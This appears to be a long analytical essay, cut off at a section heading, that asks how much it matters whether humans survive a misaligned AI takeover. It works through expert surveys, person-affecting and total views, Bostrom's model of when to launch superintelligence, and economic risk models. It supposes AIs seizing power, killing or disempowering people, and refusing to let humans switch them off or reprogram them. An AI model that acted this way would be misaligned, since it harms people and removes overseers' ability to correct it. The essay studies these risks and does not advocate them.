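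That consistency is reassuring about the wording, but it does not help us estimate e. A researcher who thinks there is a 4.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of disempowerment without extinction would answer 5%, and so would one who thinks the reverse. If all of these outcomes involve takeovers, e is 98% for the first researcher and 2% for the second.

The combined answer is closer to p, the chance that a takeover happens at all, but it is only a rough guide to p because terrorists could use AI to kill everyone without any AI seizing power. It is also an upper limit on the chance of extinction from AI, so someone who answers 5% must put that chance at 5% or less. Quoting the median as the chance that AI kills everyone therefore mistakes an upper limit for an estimate.

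*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for the audience at a Harvard event and got a much higher mean answer before the event, 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. But even a representative sample would not have shown how respondents divided their estimates between extinction and disempowerment.

Newer surveys separate deaths from loss of power, but they do not measure e. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, asked readers of an online forum how likely they thought a catastrophe with mass loss of life was, and how likely disempowerment without such a catastrophe was, assuming someone builds AI as capable as humans. The median was 15% for each. Only 12 people answered, and mass loss of life can fall far short of extinction. In the same polls, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count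 disempowerment as "doom", so they would probably leave it out of any p(doom) they quoted.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the largest recent effort, surveyed a panel of experts in May and June. The median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. These figures exclude takeovers that kill few people and include catastrophes that leave humans in charge, such as an AI-designed pandemic. To measure e, a survey would have to ask forecasters to assume that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power, then estimate the chance that no humans are alive a fixed number of years later.

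### Low, middle and high settings

Until someone runs that survey, it makes sense to use several values. The settings below are round numbers meant to cover most of the disagreement, and they use Greenblatt's definition of extinction. They include expected deaths as well as e because deaths matter most on some moral views.

| Setting | Chance of extinction (e) | Expected share of people killed | Expected deaths, out of 8 billion | Average share killed if humanity survives |
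|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 25% | 2 billion | 17% |
| Middle | 25% | 50% | 4 billion | 33% |
| High | 90% | 95% | 7.6 billion | 50% |

The low setting suits someone who agrees with MacAskill that sparing people takes so few resources that some AI would do it. The middle setting is Greenblatt's published estimate, though his later comments imply a somewhat higher one. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose a value above the high setting.

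The choice between these settings should depend more on whether an AI would make small sacrifices to keep humans alive than on how violent its takeover would be. Greenblatt estimates that the violence of the takeover adds only about four percentage points to e. By his reasoning, e would rise from 25% to nearly 100% if he became certain that an AI would give human survival no weight.

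## Counting only the people who exist

The odds of surviving an AI takeover matter most on person-affecting views, which count only harm to particular people. On these views, each person the AI spares reduces the harm of the takeover by an amount that depends on the life that person goes on to have.

### Why everyone dying would be bad

Nearly everyone thinks it would be terrible if an AI killed all humans, but they disagree about why. In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted the answers by distinguishing the process of going extinct, which may involve terror, pain and billions of early deaths, from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the process. On further-loss views the state is bad as well, because it rules out future happiness, art, knowledge or something else of value. On pro-extinctionist views the state is better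 than humanity's continued existence, though most people who hold such views still think a violent process would be very bad.

Torres illustrates this with a graph of a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Badness rises with the number of deaths, and the three camps disagree only about what the line does when the last person dies. It goes flat for an equivalence theorist, jumps for a further-loss theorist and falls for a pro-extinctionist. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the jump was far larger than the whole rise before it. If the equivalence theorist is right, killing half of humanity is about half as bad as killing everyone.

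The camps disagree most sharply about extinction in which nobody gets hurt. Suppose an AI uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist sees nothing bad in this, and a pro-extinctionist welcomes it. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, a further-loss theorist, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

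An equivalence theorist can still care a great deal about preventing extinction. Torres, who mostly accepts such a view, points out that the last generation might suffer in a way that victims of smaller disasters do not, because nobody could comfort them with the thought that humanity would go on. This suffering would make extinction somewhat worse, beyond the number of deaths. The calculations below leave it out.

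They also assume that death harms the person who dies, by taking away the life they would have had. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus deny this. They would see little harm in an AI that killed everyone instantly and painlessly, and more harm in one that left people alive and unhappy.

### Two arguments that missing people are no loss

Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) gave an early defense of the idea that we have no duty to create happy people. He imagined a country, Fervia, whose king announces that its general happiness will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join it. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks having a happy child likewise raises total or average happiness without making the child happier, because there was no earlier, less happy child to compare it with.

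Narveson reads utilitarianism as the rule that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, so nobody breaks the rule by failing to create someone. He concludes that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without, and that preferring the first is a matter of taste.

However, Narveson thinks we do have a duty not to have a child we know would be miserable, since the misery would be real and we could have prevented it. On his view, it is no loss if happy generations never live because an AI killed everyone, but miserable generations born under AI rule would count against the takeover, even though they would not have existed without it.

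Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about extinction without adding up happiness. In *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four possible reasons why it would be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilization.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns takes a contractualist approach. Roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and only objections that individuals can make on their own behalf count. People whom the AI is going to kill can object, as can people who live in dread of it, but people who never exist cannot. She therefore accepts only the last two reasons. Critics have replied that contractualism itself does not rule out a merely possible person having a claim to exist.

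Both reasons she accepts also apply to a takeover that leaves some people alive, since it could kill billions and traumatize the survivors. But contractualists usually compare individuals' objections instead of adding up harms, so an expected-value calculation only approximates their view.

### What a spared life is worth

In the middle setting, which uses Redwood Research's figures, humanity survives 75% of takeovers, and in those an average of 65% of people live. Someone alive when the takeover begins therefore has a 0.75 × 0.65 chance of surviving it, or about 49%.

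Suppose survivors live exactly as well as they would have under human control. If H is 1 and X is 0, D is 0.65, because 65% of people survive and the rest die. The survival share is also 0.65, so the ratio is 1 − (0.75 × 0.65), or about 0.51. Preventing a takeover is worth about half as much as it would be if every takeover killed everyone.

Under this assumption, the ratio is the expected share of people killed. It is 0.25 in the low setting and 0.95 in the high one, so prevention is worth nearly four times as much to someone who accepts the high estimate as to someone who accepts the low one. Someone who spends equal amounts on preventing takeovers and on another way of saving lives might reasonably change that split if they revised their estimate of how many people would die.

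Caring about people is different from caring about the human species. The online essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* calls concern for the species "human species preservationism", and notes that it can justify imposing large sacrifices on people alive now to make the species slightly safer. If a few thousand people survived an AI takeover, a preservationist would have most of what they wanted, but on a person-affecting view the takeover would be almost as bad as extinction.

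### What survivors would lose

Survivors might not live as well as they would have under human control, and they would certainly lose self-government. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that if we were lucky, intelligent computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we should not want this even if the owner is kind. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit, who thinks freedom requires more than being left alone. On this account, one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever uses that power. An AI that could do whatever it liked to people would therefore dominate them, however well it treated them.

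It is less clear how much worse this would make anyone's life. Most people today have almost no influence over what their civilization does, and many live under governments they cannot remove, yet plenty of them have good lives. Under AI rule, people might mind their lack of influence more because they could not hope for reform. They might also be worse off even without minding, if freedom is part of what makes a life good.

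If losing self-government made survivors' lives 10% less valuable, the ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.56. If it made them half as valuable, the ratio would be 0.76. Someone would have to think life without self-government is hardly worth living for its loss alone to make prevention worth nearly as much as if everyone died.

Survivors would also be less secure, since the AI could change its plans at any time. If there were a 1% chance each year that it killed the people it had spared, someone who would otherwise live another 40 years could expect about 33, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the life intact. The same risk would take away almost all of a very long life, reducing an expected 1,400 years to about 93.

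Survivors might live badly even if the AI never deliberately harmed them, for instance in shelters on a ruined planet. Greenblatt acknowledges that living people could suffer outcomes worse than death. If enough of them did, the ratio would exceed 1.

### The benefits that never arrive

The largest loss from an AI takeover might be benefits that people do not yet have. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* predicts that AI that shares human preferences would make people much richer and could extend their lives by speeding up medical research. People would lose these benefits in a takeover unless the AI chose to provide them. The paper concludes that work on aligning AI is clearly valuable for people alive today, while expressing doubt that this work has much value on a total view.

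We can put a number on this using the life expectancies in Bostrom's (2026) *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which models when to launch superintelligent AI. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

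Suppose each person would get 1,400 years under human control, while survivors of a takeover get 40 ordinary years. Each survivor then gets just under 3% of what they would otherwise have had. Since only 49% of people survive, the average person keeps about 1.4%, so preventing a takeover is worth about 0.99 times as much as it would be if every takeover killed everyone.

The table gives the ratio for the three settings, using the same 40 and 1,400 years in the last row.

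| Life of a survivor | Low (25% killed) | Middle (51% killed) | High (95% killed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as under human control | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Half as good | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 40 years instead of 1,400 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The death toll makes a large difference in the first row and almost none in the last. Redwood Research's claim that the odds of extinction should hardly affect what we do can therefore be true even for someone who ignores future generations, provided they expect human control to bring enormous benefits. In that case, the average person would also lose far more in a takeover, about 1,380 of the 1,400 years at stake, compared with about 20 when 40 are at stake.

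The 0.99 is sensitive to several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that human control guarantees people 1,400 years of life. Humans might never build superintelligence, or they might build it and find that aging is harder to cure than Bostrom supposes. If people have only a 10% chance of getting 1,400 years and otherwise get 40, the expected life under human control is 176 years and the ratio is 0.89. With a 1% chance, the ratio is 0.64.

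Survivors might also benefit from the AI's medicine. If they got the full 1,400 years, the ratio would return to 0.51, but the 1% annual risk of being killed would raise it to 0.97.

Finally, the calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom suggests that many people would value an extra decade less if they already expected to live for centuries, and he takes a moderate rate of decline from health economics. At that rate, 40 years are worth about 7% as much as 1,400, and the ratio is 0.96. Because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40, the value of extra years would have to decline much faster to bring the ratio near 0.51.

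Someone could accept all the numbers and still reject the result because they think losing a life you have is worse than missing a benefit you never had. A person who dies at 30 in a takeover seems to be harmed more than one who dies at 80 when an AI could have kept them alive for another thousand years. If only the first kind of loss counts, survivors who keep their 40 years have lost little, and the ratio moves back towards 0.51. In the middle setting, this choice alone roughly halves the ratio.

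### People who will exist anyway

So far, we have counted only people alive at the time of the takeover. But if people survive, they may go on having children for thousands of years, and the AI may create other beings whose lives matter.

Greaves and MacAskill use this point in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) to argue that preventing a takeover can matter enormously even if adding happy people to the world has no value. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to be badly off, so the resulting state is "at worst neutral" on a person-affecting view. A takeover could leave a very large population, because an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and settle other stars, and it might want many workers. Those workers might mostly be AIs, but Greaves and MacAskill think such beings could matter morally. If the population will be large either way, preventing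 a takeover changes how good its members' lives are, which nearly everyone cares about.

But they would not be the same people, a difficulty Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each of us exists only because two particular people conceived a child at a particular time. A takeover would change whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed under human control. Greaves and MacAskill themselves note that even trivial actions tend to affect who exists far into the future. If a woman born under AI rule in 2300 has a life worth living, it is hard to see how the takeover was bad for her, because without it she would never have been born.

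This does not affect the calculations above, since everyone in them is alive before the takeover. But it could undermine the argument about later generations, and philosophers answer it in different ways.

One answer is to accept that later generations do not count unless their lives are miserable. This is a **narrow** person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person than the alternative would have been. Uncomfortably, it implies that if an AI kept a hundred generations of humans in a zoo, with lives barely worth living, only the first generation would have lost anything. In the strictest version, we cannot rank two outcomes if different people exist in them. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes the view implausible, and it would leave us unable to rank most large choices.

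A **wide** person-affecting view allows comparisons between different people. In the version Greaves and MacAskill describe, we match each member of the smaller population with a member of the larger one and compare their welfare. Suppose ten billion people would exist under human control, each with a welfare of 8, and six billion different people would exist under AI rule, each with a welfare of 3. Matching the six billion with six billion of the ten gives a loss of 5 per pair, or 30 billion in all. The other four billion do not count, because nobody is worse off for their absence. On a total view, the loss would be 80 billion − 18 billion, or 62 billion. The takeover is bad on both views, and Greaves and MacAskill say this tends to be true of the AI catastrophes they discuss.

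Other philosophers use "wide" for the idea that being brought into existence can be good for someone, even though it cannot be better for them than never existing. *The Time Relative Account of Interests*, an essay on utilitarian ethics, accepts wide reasons alongside narrow ones and impersonal ones, which do not depend on anything being good or bad for an individual, but holds that the narrow reasons are sometimes stronger. On this approach, the woman born in 2300 has reason to be glad she exists, but the happier people who would have lived in her place also count. The people whom extinction would prevent from being born count too, so Narveson's conclusion no longer holds.

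A contractualist can avoid comparing particular people by asking whether anyone in a certain position could reasonably reject a principle. Whoever is born under AI rule could object to a principle that let companies gamble with later generations' freedom, even though different people would have been born under a better principle.

Strangely, the matching method can rank a takeover that humanity survives as worse than extinction. Suppose an AI spares everyone now alive, and a hundred later generations, each of eight billion people, live half as well as their counterparts would have under human control. Their loss is equivalent to 400 billion good lives. If the AI had instead killed everyone and created no beings who matter morally, the loss would be eight billion lives, because there would be no later generations to compare with their counterparts. The method therefore counts the takeover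 that spares everyone as fifty times as bad as extinction, even though everyone born after it has a life worth living and none of them would wish that humanity had died out.

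## Whether survival changes the case for delaying AI

Launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might lead to a takeover that puts lives at risk. Delaying it also puts lives at risk, because about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might save most of them. For someone who counts only people alive today, the best time to launch depends partly on how many people would survive a takeover, and even more on how long the survivors would live.

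### Launching now or never

Bostrom's model of this choice uses the life expectancies from the previous section, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. He counts only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who will certainly die soon without it.

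In the simplest version, the world either launches superintelligence immediately, with a chance x that everyone dies at once, or never does. Launching gives the longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This limit depends mostly on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if x were below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%. For a 1,400-year life, valuing later years less, at the moderate rate from the previous section, lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

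Bostrom defines x as the chance of human extinction, but a footnote adds that it could more generally be the expected fraction of people who die. His model therefore treats a 50% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that half of people die. He also notes that a launch could be worthwhile even if the chance of misalignment is higher than the acceptable chance of extinction, plausibly up to 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

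### If half of people survive

We can check that figure by putting survivors into the formula. Let p be the chance that launching leads to a takeover, and suppose that a takeover kills half of humanity. If survivors get 40 ordinary years, the average person can expect 20 years after a takeover. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 + p × 20 > 40

which is true whenever p is below about 98.6%. The chance of survival has hardly changed the answer.

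If the AI gives survivors its medicine and they live for 1,400 years, the average person can expect 700 years after a takeover. That is far more than 40, so launching passes the test even if a takeover is certain. Survivors would need only a little over 80 years each for launching to pass.

Launching an AI that is certain to take over and kill four billion people should not pass any sensible test so easily. Counting years of life ignores the survivors' loss of self-government and treats a year in a shelter as equal to a year of freedom. It cannot represent a life worse than death, because the lowest possible score is zero years. It also ignores how the years are distributed, so 1,400 years for half of humanity scores higher than 40 years for everyone. Comparing an immediate launch only with never launching leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

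Survival matters more when superintelligence would bring smaller benefits. The table gives the highest chance of takeover at which launching still raises life expectancy.

| What a takeover does | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 97% | 33% |
| Kills half; survivors get 40 years | 98.6% | 50% |
| Kills half; survivors get the same years as after a success | 100% | 67% |

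Someone who expects AI medicine to add only 20 years should therefore care a great deal about how many people a takeover would spare.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next considers postponing the launch while researchers make AI safer. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, and that the risk of catastrophe falls each year by a fixed percentage of its current level. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the deaths that year that a successful launch would have prevented.

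If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, Bostrom's formula implies waiting about nine years, by which time the risk is about 32%. Life expectancy would then be 774 years with the wait, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

In most of his settings, the best delay is less than ten years. A short wait is best when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Intermediate rates of progress favor the longest waits. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, it is best never to launch.

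Discounting, or giving less weight to later benefits, usually lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, the wait in the example rises from about nine years to about 15, and the risk at launch falls to 23%. But if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

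In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. Bostrom often finds that a pause at that stage, lasting months or a few years, is worthwhile and summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

We can also add survivors to this model. In the example, if a takeover kills half of people and leaves the rest 40 years to live, the best delay for extra safety work falls only from 8.8 years to 8.5. But if we expect the AI to treat the survivors' illnesses, so that they live another 1,400 years, a 50% chance of takeover is only as bad as a 25% chance that everyone dies, and it is best to launch immediately.

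Bostrom's constant death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. A rate of 2.5% implies 200 million deaths among eight billion people in the first year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.78%. With a constant rate of 0.78%, the best wait in the example would be about 28 years instead of nine. That is probably too long, because death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is likely between the two.

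### What a year of delay costs in lives

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die who might otherwise have been saved.

At current death rates, a year's delay costs at most about 62 million lives. Among eight billion people, that equals the expected deaths from 0.78 points of extinction risk, so a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by that much. Ten points are worth 800 million lives, about 13 times the cost of waiting a year. One point is worth 80 million, but a ten-year delay would cost about 620 million. (Barnett's figure of nearly a billion is higher than current death rates imply.)

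If a takeover kills half of people instead of everyone, each percentage point of takeover risk means half as many deaths, so a year's delay must cut the risk by twice as much to break even, or about 1.55 points. The break-even cut is 3.1 points in the low setting from earlier, where a takeover kills 25% of people, and 0.82 in the high setting. Barnett's two verdicts are the same in all three settings, so the chance of survival doesn't affect them. It does matter in closer cases. If a year's delay loses 62 million lives and cuts takeover risk by one point, it saves 80 million lives when a takeover kills everyone, but only 40 million when it kills half.

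We can connect this with the speed of safety progress. Suppose again that a year's work removes 5% of the current risk of takeover.

| Current chance of takeover | Fall in one year | Worth a year if a takeover kills everyone? | Worth a year if it kills half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | No | No |
| 20% | 1 point | Yes | No |
| 50% | 2.5 points | Yes | Yes |

These break-even points assume that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A slow rollout reduces the harm from delay less than one might expect, because a year's delay also pushes back every later stage of the rollout. But delay would do less harm if AI never prevented some deaths, or if ordinary medicine would have caught up. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would break even at 0.39 points for a takeover that kills everyone. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which age-related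 decline is about to slow by 90% without superintelligence, so that waiting 50 years would harm existing people less than waiting ten years does now.

Counting lives treats all deaths as equally bad. That is reasonable if AI would give everyone 1,400 more years, whatever their age. But most people who die in a given year are old, and if AI only cured their current illnesses, they might gain ten years each. The average victim of a takeover would lose 40. In that case, counting years of life instead of lives would cut the break-even point to about 0.19 percentage points.

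The largest disagreement is over how much a delay would improve safety. Barnett thinks it would hardly help, and that extinction from AI is very unlikely anyway. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them. One reader replied that this is a reason to go slowly, because people adapt more easily to gradual change. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that alignment leaves no room for trial and error, because an AI that has taken control will not let people switch it off or reprogram it. This seems right about a takeover, though people can still learn a great deal from the failures of weaker systems.

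A badly designed pause could even increase the risk. Bostrom notes, for example, that development could move into military programs or to less careful countries, or that computing power could build up during the pause and make later progress sudden. He thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its head start for extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In the calculations above, a pause that leaves the risk unchanged loses up to 62 million lives a year and saves nobody, whether or not people would survive a takeover.

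### Objections to counting years of life

One reader of Bostrom's paper imagined a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise to 42 years, so the plan passes the same test as launching an AI with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Nearly everyone would think the plan monstrous. The reader argued that the launch is even worse if we care at all about future generations, because the plan leaves 240 million people who could have descendants, but the launch would probably leave nobody.

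Bostrom replied that he had shown only that launching superintelligence increases life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, in a model that ignores how the gains are distributed. He had not claimed that such a risk was acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to continue, even if the results were the same. That distinction is doubtful, since a company that launched superintelligence knowing the risk would be doing more than allowing something to happen.

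Other critics say that existing people want more than long lives. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might prefer to hurry for their grandparents' sake. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive, so it does not answer people who care whether humanity continues.

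Even modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. Another reader modified Bostrom's model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the example where a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, this extends the wait from about nine years to about 22 and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept this change, because the wish for humanity to continue belongs to people who already exist. If a takeover would leave many people alive and able to have children, that wish would be partly satisfied, and there would be less reason to wait. In this version, the case for delay depends on whether anyone survives as well as on how many die.

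In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for a reckless policy while leaving himself room to say he was only exploring one moral perspective. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the model. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject the question itself and would not agree to even 1%. He cites no survey to support this guess.

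Häggström's point about consent does not depend on that guess. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to launch superintelligence. He thinks nobody should build it without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. If people refused, it would be wrong to override them even if launching would lengthen their lives, just as a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who says no. A high chance of surviving a takeover might make people more willing to consent, but they would still have to be asked.

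In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom has argued that it is useful to work out what each serious moral view implies, even if the right view combines several of them. He does not say that he accepts the person-affecting view overall. He has also pointed out that governments usually act on an even narrower basis, giving little weight to people now living in other countries. He warns in his paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives.

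### What economic models find

Economists have studied the similar question of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines a planner who must decide how long to use AI to speed up growth when each year of use carries the same risk that everyone dies. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, rich people gain little by becoming richer but still lose everything if they die. Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes.

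Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest risk a planner should accept if a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. They compare growth of 1.75% a year without advanced AI with growth of 30% a year if AI takes over the economy and shares human goals. In their model, higher risk aversion means that extra consumption loses value faster. The table's second column gives their results at a 3% discount rate. The third adapts their formula to a misaligned AI that kills half of humanity and leaves the rest as well off as if nobody had built it.

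| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk if everyone dies | Acceptable risk if half survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.56% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.002% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic. When risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, and fairly comfortable people are already so close to it that even enormous wealth cannot make up for a small risk of death. If humans would survive a takeover, the acceptable risk roughly doubles in the lower two rows, but it is still far smaller than most estimates of the chance of takeover. Someone with a risk aversion of 1.5 who thinks a takeover has a 10% chance should refuse to launch whether or not humans would survive.

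In Growiec and Prettner's model, a social planner with a risk aversion of only 1 would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But they treat every misaligned takeover as being as bad as extinction, so their estimate of how much to spend is too high if many people would survive with reasonable lives.

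These limits are much lower than Bostrom's 97% mainly because the models assume different benefits from AI. In Growiec and Prettner's main results, AI speeds up growth but doesn't lengthen lives. Bostrom assumes that AI multiplies life expectancy by 35, and extra years of healthy life lose their value much more slowly than extra consumption does. The models also differ in whose losses they count. Growiec and Prettner's planner values human consumption at every future date, so extinction means losing all the discounted value of humanity's future, whereas Bostrom counts only the remaining years of people now alive.

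## Counting the long-term future

The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model discounts the future, so the well-being of people born a thousand years from now barely counts. On a total view without discounting, their well-being counts as much as anyone's today, and there could be an enormous number of them. For someone who accepts this view and expects humans to spread beyond Earth, the chance that humans would survive an AI takeover barely changes the value of preventing one.

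### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes. The online profile *Derek Parfit* lists them as follows:

- Peace.
- A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
- A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Everyone agrees that a war killing 99% of people is worse than peace, and that one killing 100% is worse still. Parfit expected most people to think that the first step is the larger one, and in deaths it is. With eight billion people alive, the first step adds 7.92 billion deaths and the second adds 80 million.

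Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much larger. The British Psychological Society explains his reasoning that civilization could continue for millions of years if even a tiny fraction of people survived, but would end if everyone died.

### How many people the future could hold

Other writers think humanity could have far more than millions of years on one planet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars and that ten billion people could live around an average star, which gives 10²³ people at any one time.

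He reached a much higher figure by assuming that computers could run human minds. If a computer drawing on one star's energy could do 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷, each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. The calculations below use the lower figure.

The title refers to the cost of delay. On the lower figure, every second before humans settle the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. This sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, and no delay we could realistically cause would last more than decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since that is about 1% of a billion years. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss if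 humans never spread at all, as the online entry *Astronomical waste* points out.)

Counting future people greatly changes the case for delaying AI. When only people alive today count, a year's delay has to cut the chance of extinction by up to 0.78 percentage points to break even. On Bostrom's figures, a ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough. Barnett's example of a delay that isn't worthwhile, ten years for a one-point reduction in risk, becomes well worthwhile.

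Bostrom's conclusion does not require utilitarianism. It holds for any view that gives a person's welfare the same weight no matter how many others are already happy or when it occurs. He thinks it still holds if both conditions are weakened somewhat. The conclusion also assumes that future lives would be worth living.

### Survivors who cannot rebuild

Parfit's argument depends on what the surviving 1% could do. The 80 million survivors of his nuclear war would control a ruined planet, and their descendants could rebuild. Survivors of an AI takeover would live under a power that could stop them from rebuilding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that similar losses can be temporary or permanent, depending on what possibilities for restoration remain.

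The table compares Parfit's outcomes with two takeovers. It assumes that survivors of a takeover stay on Earth and never regain control. It also assumes that an AI civilization has no value of its own, which the next section questions.

| Outcome | People alive just afterward | People the future could hold at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 8 billion | 10²³ |
| Nuclear war kills 99%, survivors rebuild | 80 million | 10²³ |
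| Takeover kills nobody | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Takeover kills everyone | 0 | 0 |

On the total view, Parfit's large gap now falls between the second row and the third. A takeover that kills nobody is almost as bad as extinction, and a war that kills 7.92 billion people is far better than either. The war is still far better if its survivors have only a 1% chance of rebuilding, because a 1% chance of 10²³ people is worth over a hundred billion times as much as a certainty of eight billion. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt the total view.

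Survivors in the third row would be in the position of the giant pandas in MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk*. The paper also points out that someone who cared only about the survival of a civilization descended from humans would have no reason to work on AI alignment, since an AI that killed everyone would carry on such a civilization.

MacAskill put this more bluntly in his reply to Hutchinson. He thinks that in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity, the AI goes on to settle the stars, so AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He gave a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change how valuable the resulting civilization is in the long run.

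### The survival share on the total view

We can now calculate the survival share. Let H be 10²³, X be 0 and D be eight billion, all measured in people living good lives at one time. If both futures last equally long, their length cancels out. Then:

s = 8 × 10⁹ / 10²³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁴

That is eight parts in a hundred trillion. With a 25% chance of extinction, the ratio is 1 − (0.75 × 8 × 10⁻¹⁴), which is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. Raising the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% changes the ratio by about as little. This is the strongest case for Redwood Research's claim that the odds of extinction should hardly affect what we do.

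Treating the survivors better on Earth cannot change the ratio much, because on this view the survival share s is roughly the share of the stars that humans get. If the AI gave them a billionth of its resources, s would be about 10⁻⁹. If it gave them a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, s would be 0.01 and the ratio 0.99.

A small chance of regaining control would matter much more than the survivors' own lives. If the survivors had a 1% chance of recovering everything, s would again be about 0.01. On the total view, the value of survival therefore depends largely on whether the loss of control is permanent.

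Even if humans would probably never settle the supercluster, s stays very small. If they have a one-in-a-million chance of settling it and otherwise stay on Earth, H is about 10¹⁷ and s is under one in ten million. For s to reach 0.5, the chance of settlement would have to fall to about 8 in 10¹⁴.

Someone who is certain that humans would stay on Earth gets the opposite result. H is then eight billion people, the same as D if the survivors live equally well, so s is 1. The total view therefore implies a tiny survival share only if the future could be enormous. Someone who thinks tiny chances of enormous outcomes shouldn't decide what we do can also reject that tiny share.

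### Carlsmith's sixth premise

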